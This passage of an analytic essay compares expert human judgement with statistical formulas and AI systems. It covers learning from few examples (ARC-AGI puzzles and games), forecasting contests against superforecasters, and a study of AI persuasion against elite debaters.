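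The Oregon faculty later rated 111 of the admitted students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19 with these later ones, though this figure is based on just 23 students because the committee had kept changing its scale. Predictions using fitted weights correlated at 0.38 for students outside the sample used to fit them, and predictions using equal weights correlated at 0.48. The table shows the correlations between predictions and outcomes in this case and three others that Dawes reports.

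| Prediction | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis: 861 patients, 11 cues | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students: 10 cues, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students: 3 cues | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

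The amount of data affected which formula did best. Fitted weights easily beat equal weights with 861 patients, about 78 for each cue, but lost to them with 90 students, nine for each cue. Dawes says fitting may not be worthwhile until there are 15 or 20 cases per cue. Equal weights beat the judges in every row, even when there was little data.

Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, with each cue pointing in the right direction. On average, even these weights did better than the judges. This is hard to explain if expert judgement consists of weighing the cues skilfully. The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. Suppose a judge's underlying policy has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, but half the variance in her ratings is noise from sources such as her mood and the order of the files. The noise lowers her correlation to 0.5 × √0.5, or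 about 0.35.

A formula can remove the inconsistency from a person's judgments without adding any knowledge. In one study, researchers used the past diagnoses of 29 clinicians to work out how heavily each one weighted each cue, then used the resulting formulas to make diagnoses. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it applied that clinician's own weights the same way every time.

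Sometimes one number is enough, as in the rule that estimated this week's flu from the last official figure. In another study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

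### What experts still have to supply

These formulas depend on people for nearly everything except the arithmetic. People have to decide that college grades matter, know that higher grades are a good sign, and turn vague impressions into numbers. Dawes thought that people are good at these tasks but bad at combining the results. His best illustration is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, coded what they saw, and rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did predict survival.

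Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition can be trusted when there are reliable cues and good feedback, and they describe experts who could do without a formula. Some nurses in newborn intensive care units could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't say how at first, but researchers who took them through particular cases found a set of cues. Some of these were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

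A machine with plenty of data can still rely on the wrong cues. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its cues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already detected. More records would not have fixed that choice of cue. Nobody has compared the tool with the nurses, whose patients were different.

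Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to clearly outperform people in two kinds of environment. The first is where cues are weak, because people struggle to notice them and use them consistently. The second is where outcomes are almost perfectly predictable, because people's attention occasionally lapses, which is why automatic trains suit airports. Between these extremes, an expert who has had good feedback may do as well as any formula. They note that research like Meehl's has not produced a case where clinicians missed a strong cue that a formula detected.

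They also list what a formula needs, including a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions unlikely to change. Dawes would do without the first two. He was willing to use equal weights to predict something as vague as "professional self-actualization", which nobody could measure for 20 years. It is hard to see how anyone could tell if such a formula was wrong.

Small formulas are still widely used. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether they will reoffend, to make decisions about them. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods and a small set of hand-picked cues. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since a simple model's failures are easier to foresee.

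Dawes believed that people's special expertise was knowing what to look for. His example was the chess grandmaster, who considers no more moves than a weaker player but considers the right ones. AlphaZero later learned which moves to consider without a human expert to pick the cues, but it used 20 million games to do so.

### Words, characters and video games

People have long seemed far ahead of machines in sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A child hears roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so fewer than 100 million by the age of 12. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

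The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues have studied this gap. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character among 20 written by someone else. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and a neural network designed for such comparisons was wrong 8% of the time. The researchers' own program was wrong only 3.3% of the time, because it treated each character as a sequence of pen strokes and had learned from other alphabets how people draw. This strong inductive bias replaced most of the data, but the researchers had designed it for this one task.

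Two years later, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake and three colleagues discussed a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from the screen. It practised each game for about 924 hours, while its human competitor practised for two. At Frostbite, a game about building an igloo, it still scored less than a tenth as much as the human. Lake and his colleagues argued that machines would need something like a child's grasp of objects, causes and other people's goals.

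Comparing children with language models is unfair in one respect, because the models' training text also covers tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest, isolates language by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text or, in a stricter version, 10 million. Many of its tests check whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". In 2023 the winning models outperformed some models trained on trillions of words.

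A machine can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, although the winning models were trained on the same text many times. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher in the 2024 contest, which suggests that computation can partly make up for a shortage of words. However, these small models contain little knowledge of the world and cannot converse as well as a 12-year-old.

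### Puzzles that allow no practice

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a test of sample efficiency now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, each shape might fall to the bottom, or the largest one might change colour. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can touch. Each puzzle is different, so nobody can memorise the answers.

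According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version of the test scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, at least two untrained people solved each puzzle, out of up to ten who tried it. This doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all.

Machines did badly on these puzzles for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It cost about $27 a puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second.

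These scores may be weaker evidence of learning from few examples than they seem. A developer can have a model repeatedly invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until it has practised on millions. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a grid of numbers, referred to the colours that ARC puzzles assign to those numbers, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

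### Learning a new game in fewer moves than people

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click, and has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The foundation's automated checks ran up to a million steps of random play to make sure that blind search could not win any level after the first.

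The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. If people need h actions for a level and the machine needs a, the machine earns (h/a)² of the credit, with no bonus for taking far fewer actions than people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a machine taking twice as many actions as people keeps a quarter of the credit. Only actions in the game count, so spending more on computation does not itself lower the score.

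At first, people far outscored the machines, and every leading model scored below 1% in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew from training. For July, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97%.

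ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the first of these systems, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels at its highest reasoning setting, and about half as many on average. The baseline came from about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for puzzle skill. The organisers had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The median is an easier target than the second-best of ten players, the baseline that The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch, but halving the median number of actions is still a big margin.

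Astra kept compact notes on where things were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate trial where it could write and run code, it built a program to find routes through a maze game, added rules for combat, modelled the moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. It used a few moves to work out the rules and then planned inside its model of the game, where it could make attempts without using moves. DeepMind's Atari program had to get nearly all its experience from the game itself.

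Astra's score depended heavily on the software connecting it to the game. Its best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it reached 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The second setup seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their train of thought after every move.

Astra saved moves, but its computation was expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games that *Schema* (2026) reports in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra cost nearly 20 times as much per game as a person who completed it.

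The scores alone cannot rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games. But practice would have had to teach something fairly general, because the designers rejected games that were too alike. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. Experience with grid puzzles was not enough, since Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two older tests but only 2.55% on the games.

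The games are unfamiliar to the player at the start, but their rules are fixed and their goals are definite, which makes them a relatively easy kind of novelty. Astra's success is evidence against the idea that a machine needs a large data set *about the task*, but it doesn't show that a machine can manage with little data when the rules themselves keep changing.

### How to count what a learner already knows

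A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given three customer complaints, each with the code that a particular company uses for that type, it can assign a code to a fourth. Researchers call this in-context learning, and none of the model's adjustable numbers change while it happens. The model also relies on its training text, much as people rely on evolution and upbringing.

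Humans inherit far less information from evolution than a language model receives in training. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can pass on at most about 750 megabytes. The text used to train Llama 3 would take up tens of terabytes. Evolution tested an enormous number of animals, but each child inherits only a very short summary of the results. Measured strictly by information received, people are probably still more sample-efficient than language models, at least at learning a first language.

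People can learn what a dog is from a few examples, but they need many more to become good at chess, surgery or firefighting. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and needs some 10,000 hours to acquire the skill. The ARC Prize Foundation says that AI reasoning is tied to knowledge of a subject and that human reasoning is not, but research on experts suggests that human skill can depend on such knowledge too.

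A comparison of how efficiently machines and children learn should count all the training text. But the claim is about who performs better, so the additional examples needed for the next task matter more. A developer does the general training only once, because she can copy the model.

Even by this more generous count, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in-context learning is sample-efficient only for a limited set of tasks. They are probably right that there is a limit, but results on the ARC games show that it has moved a long way since they wrote in 2025. Their essay is a better guide to where the limit might lie. Much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, and firms may refuse to share what they do record. A model may then have to learn separately in each industry, or even each company, from experience that is slow and costly to collect. Robots face a similar shortage, since the web has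 little information on how hard to grip an egg.

A machine needs a great deal of relevant knowledge, but that knowledge need not come from a large data set about the task. Experts supplied it to Burgess's tally by choosing the signs, and general training supplied much of it to Astra. Where neither source covers a task, a machine is likely to need many more examples than a person who already has the right background. A new employee who has spent years around other people can learn from a few awkward meetings which colleague to consult before changing a price. A model trained on every management textbook may need far more help to learn this, unless someone has kept a record of those meetings.

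## Whether forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy

If the claim is right, machines should have difficulty predicting elections, wars and central bank decisions. Each of these events happens only once, the closest past cases took place in different circumstances, and nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. A computer can't make a thousand forecasts and submit the best one, because there is no way to identify the best one in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor also named forecasting as one of two tasks at which they predicted AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people.

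Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts and found them barely more accurate than random guesses. Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real forecasting skill, whom he called superforecasters.

Forecasts improve when skilled forecasters are selected and when they work in teams. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that crowds of elite forecasters were much more accurate than crowds three times as large made up of slightly less accomplished ones. In a University of Pennsylvania study described by Penn Almanac, the most accurate predictions came from teams of up to 15 people who worked together and whose answers were then combined by a statistical algorithm. A machine that beats a single superforecaster could therefore still lose to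 a group of them.

### How to score a forecast

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 50% every time guarantees a score of 0.25.

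Now suppose that the event's true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected score of

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Saying 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.22, and saying 1.0 gives 0.30. No forecast can do better than 0.21 on average, so that is the irreducible error. For a true probability q and a forecast f, the general formula is

expected score = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²,

and only the second part depends on the forecaster.

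The difference between 0.21 and 0.22 is small compared with the effect of luck on the score for any single question. A forecaster who always said 0.7 about such events would need about 340 independent questions before her expected lead over one who always said 0.6 was twice its standard error. Many forecasting contests have fewer questions than that, so two forecasters can be statistically tied even when one is more skilled.

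The true probability of an event is also hard to know, because it depends on what a forecaster could find out. If 100 events all look 70% likely to a competent forecaster, a better-informed one might see that 50 of them are 90% likely and the other 50 are 50% likely. The first forecaster's expected score is 0.21, while the second's is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, and she could not tell from her results that a score better than 0.21 was possible.

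### Machines against superforecasters and professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a test called ForecastBench. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions", which come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability.

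In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results.

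Harford gives overall scores on an index where answering 50% to every question earns 50 and being certain and right every time earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9 (equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097), the best AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. Harford notes that ordinary people and untuned language models are both much closer to 50 than to 100. But a score of 100 is possible only if there is no irreducible error, so the distance from 100 doesn't measure how much anyone could improve.

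Metaculus, a forecasting platform, stages a more direct contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same new questions. The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the professionals' average lead in six seasons:

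| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

A 20-point lead could mean, for example, that the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 57%. If the lead were 0.26 points, the bots would have given it 69.8%. The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, so equally good teams would produce a gap at least that big in about 94 contests out of 100. But the contest was too small to establish a tie, because the same figures imply a margin of error of about six points in each direction. Either team could have been somewhat better.

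The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot that summer, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete alongside human forecasters. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI company whose system came third in the spring Cup. A year earlier he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, although he compares the Cup to an exhibition match.

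### How a forecasting system works

The leading systems don't just ask a chatbot for a number. Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final figure. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a similar system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and measure what some of its parts contribute. It works in four steps:

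1. **Search.** Several copies of a language model research the question separately. Each reads what it has found before deciding what to look up next. In one test, this kind of search reduced the Brier score from 0.123 to 0.114.
2. **Combine.** A single run is unreliable, because it may miss an important article or fix on the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Averaging cancels some of these errors. If the true probability is 0.7 and two runs say 0.9 and 0.5, each run adds 0.04 to the expected score, but their average adds nothing.
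3. **Reconcile.** A supervising model looks for disagreements between the runs and searches for facts that might settle them. When the researchers simply asked a model to weigh up the forecasts, it paid too much attention to outliers and did worse than a plain average.
4. **Calibrate.** Language models tend to hedge, saying 60% when 85% would be right. By the formula above, this raises the expected score from about 0.13 to 0.19. The system corrects it by pushing forecasts away from 50%. One way to do this is to square the odds, so that 60% (3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4), and 90% (9 to 1) becomes 99% (81 to 1).

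On the 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, this system scored 0.1076, compared with 0.1110 for superforecasters and 0.1451 for members of the public. Its last step used a short formula to correct much of the language models' poor calibration, a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor list as minor in humans.

Combining forecasts has limits, however. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest lost to the professionals by about 12 points a question. Averaging removes errors that differ between forecasters, but not errors that many of them share.

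The systems also do far more research than a person can. De Neufville says a language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville used to think that judgement gave people an advantage, because they know from experience how things tend to go. He now thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do.

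If he is right, speed matters more in forecasting than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, even though a forecaster may have days to answer. His view also explains how a machine can do well when an event has hardly any precedents. Although the machine has little data about the event itself, it has plenty about the people, institutions and places involved.

### Objections to the comparison

ForecastBench's human scores date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. Machines have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed, because the pool of questions used to set the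 scale had become harder.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those 39 people worked largely alone and made few updates. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the evidence on teams supports its point here. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

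Another complaint is that too many questions reward looking things up. Good Judgment notes that even the market questions include one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which depends heavily on climate data. Such questions don't test the sparse, shifting conditions that make forecasting a hard case, though finding the right data is part of forecasting, and a machine that does it better should be scored higher for it. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, but Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little to predict.

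Testing more systems also makes it more likely that one will pass the human mark by chance, which a superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* expected to happen eventually. This is a good reason to distrust the top place on a long leaderboard. It is a weaker objection to the 17 entries that were ahead on dataset questions, unless they all benefited from the same unusually easy questions.

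The Metaculus contest avoids most of these problems. People and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the professionals compete as a team. Its main weaknesses are that it has few questions and that most of them resolve within a few months.

### Are the machines copying the market?

On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's estimate from ten days before their answers are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the estimates it was given. A system could therefore look skilful by repeating the market's estimate.

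Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would score 70.93 on the index for market questions. The institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, so nearly all their apparent skill came from it, and copying it exactly would have scored higher.

Of 527 entries with enough questions to test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. This test put the entries at a slight disadvantage, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due rather than the older price that forecasters saw. But three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying even the older price.

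The human forecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% was "about right". Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so both seem to have improved on the market price. Their p-values against the market were 0.017 and 0.004, without a correction for multiple tests. Dominus thinks it fair to leave out the correction because other people had singled out these two before the analysis. That reason holds for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark as its human standard, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for its high score on the same leaderboard.

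Alur and colleagues tested their system with and without prices on 76 market questions, and blocked the main prediction markets from its searches. These are the Brier scores:

| Method | Without market price | With market price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |

The system with search beat the market without seeing its price, so it was not simply copying the market. However, the events had already happened when the system was tested, and the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed information from after the forecast date. The system also lost to the market on 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology, scoring 0.1258 to the market's 0.1106 (lower is better).

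The Financial Times compared forecasts of US interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI relied heavily on market prices and matched the market, while the superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, they put the chance of a cut at 100% when the market put it in the low 90s, and the cut came. That one success is weak evidence that their confidence was justified. Moving from 92% to 100% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, and without a cut the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score.

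Copying is thus a reasonable explanation for many respectable scores on market questions, but it doesn't explain all of the machines' progress. Bots that lost heavily to the professional forecasters at Metaculus in 2025 were level with them a year later, without being able to see the professionals' forecasts.

### How much accuracy is left to gain

If human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy, machines will level off near the human standard. Daniel Reeves, a computer scientist, has argued for this view, based partly on research he did at Yahoo. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared ways of forecasting American football games. The simplest model always gave the home team a 58% chance of winning. A slightly better one added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games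 and the visitors 50%, the forecast rose to 58% + 12.5%, or 70.5%.

Betting markets, where people had large sums at stake and could use any information they liked, did only a little better. Converted to Brier scores, the results were about 0.24 for the first model, 0.22 for the second and 0.21 for the markets. In predicting the final difference in points, the markets' typical error was 13.3 and the second model's was 13.7, about 3% larger. Two or three numbers were therefore enough to predict the results almost as well as anyone could.

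Scott Alexander doubts that this applies to politics. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he points out that sports leagues try to keep games unpredictable by capping salaries and giving weaker teams better access to new players. In football, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while the professionals' score on Metaculus is about 0.13 better. The professionals have removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football study would suggest is possible.

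Goel and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by looking separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records, which are easier to predict. The markets' advantage was still small. But even these games are harder to predict than questions with nearly certain answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month.

A small gap between two methods also doesn't mean that either is near the limit, as ARGO's success in the flu contest showed. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves adds that Alexander is too ready to extrapolate AI's recent progress. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

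Alexander tried to estimate how close forecasters are to the limit of accuracy. He used a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He then used three comparisons to guess how far above people the best possible AI might be.

| Assumption about the best possible AI | Score | Its average forecast when a market says 50% and the event will happen |
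|---|---|---|
| It improves on people as much as markets improved on simple models in the Yahoo study | 56 | 54% |
| It improves on Samotsvety as much as Samotsvety improved on earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| It improves on people as much as chess programs have | 85 | 62% |

A move from 50% to 54% is larger than it sounds because the figures are averages. Suppose a forecaster could take a set of events with a market probability of 50% and correctly sort them into two equal groups, one of events that are each 64% likely and one of events that are each 36% likely. Her average forecast for the events that happened would be 54%. To reach 62%, she would have to sort them into groups of about 75% and 25%. Her expected Brier score would then fall from 0.25 to 0.19, a larger improvement than the gap between superforecasters and the public in July 2024. Her forecasts would be useful to anyone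 making decisions that depend on those events.

Alexander's estimates are weak, as he largely admits. Some of his calculations were rough, and he did others with help from AI. The first comparison uses the Yahoo study, although he had argued that sport is a poor guide to politics. The second relies on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which suggests a score of 50. A reviewer told him that 40 was more realistic, which by the same reasoning would put the best AI at about 45 instead of 65.

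The chess comparison is the weakest because chess has no dice or hidden information, so the irreducible error is zero for a player who could calculate far enough. Modern chess programs can give top players a handicap of more than two pawns and still win. This shows that people are far from perfect play in chess, but not how much of an election depends on chance.

Better evidence comes from forecasts that improve on the best existing ones. In the test with 76 market questions, the system that used both search and prices had a Brier score about a fifth lower than the market's. On the harder set of 1,610 questions, the system was less accurate than the market, but Alur and colleagues found that combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone. These results show that some of the market's error was reducible, but not how much.

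Measuring the limit directly would require replaying the same situation many times, which is possible in games but not in history. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about the rise of civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see how often each outcome follows. The same method could reveal the true probability of an event in the game, and therefore how close people and machines come to the best possible score. This would measure the limit in at least one complicated world, though it would not settle the matter for real wars and elections.

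### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far

The results count against Gigerenzer's expectation that people have an advantage under uncertainty. The best human teams no longer have a clear lead on questions about politics, business and the economy, at least over a few months.

People may still be better at some kinds of forecasting. Alexander writes that, about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, quoted in its article on the survey, expects people to keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing, because machines are "backward looking by definition".

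People have also done poorly at forecasting AI itself, where conditions are changing fast. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and it did. That miss alone could be chance, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that people and machines share a bias.

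Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because no machine has shown a meaningful lead over a trained team. Their explanation is less certain. Machines could be level with people because both have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, or because machines are improving fast and happen to be passing people now. The professionals' lead at Metaculus fell from 20 points to about one point in a year, and the small change since then is within the margin of error. Two seasons are too few to show whether the machines' progress has levelled off or only paused.

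If people are at the limit, the bots should stay roughly level with the professionals even as the underlying models improve. A lasting 20-point lead for the bots, as large as the one the professionals held in 2025, would clearly show that this prediction was wrong. Good Judgment has proposed a more thorough test, a contest with questions chosen by decision-makers, several time horizons, and forecasts that people and machines can keep updating.

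## Whether skill at persuasion comes down to speed and volume

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest as they did about forecasting. Persuasion seems even less suited to machines, because a persuader has to work out during the conversation what will move a particular stranger. As with the apology to a neighbour, the persuader can't try ten versions and keep the best one.

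### Machines against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, totalling 18,978 conversations, that compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting data.

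In the first three experiments, participants rated a position on UK policy from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100. They then exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for the position, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, so that researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to rely on information because this had worked best in earlier experiments.

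The researchers sought out skilled human opponents. They started with random members of the public, then ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. They then recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last group were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

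| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual persuader who reliably matched the AI. The AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. In 71% of the human persuaders' conversations, they said they had relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

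The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. (This figure uses only AI conversations from the same experiment. By that method, the AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, not 4.6.)

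### The same AI at human speed

Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each one. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers limited some of the AI persuaders to human speed and message length, delaying each reply by about 92 seconds and aiming for messages averaging 51 words.

Language models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit every day. If E is the average length they wanted, M is the average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already finished, the next target was

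(E − pM) / (1 − p).

A model that had averaged 60 words by the halfway point would get a target of (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words. The messages averaged 55 words, slightly fewer than the coached debaters' 59.

At this pace, the AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Speed and length therefore seem to explain the AI's whole lead over the best people it faced.

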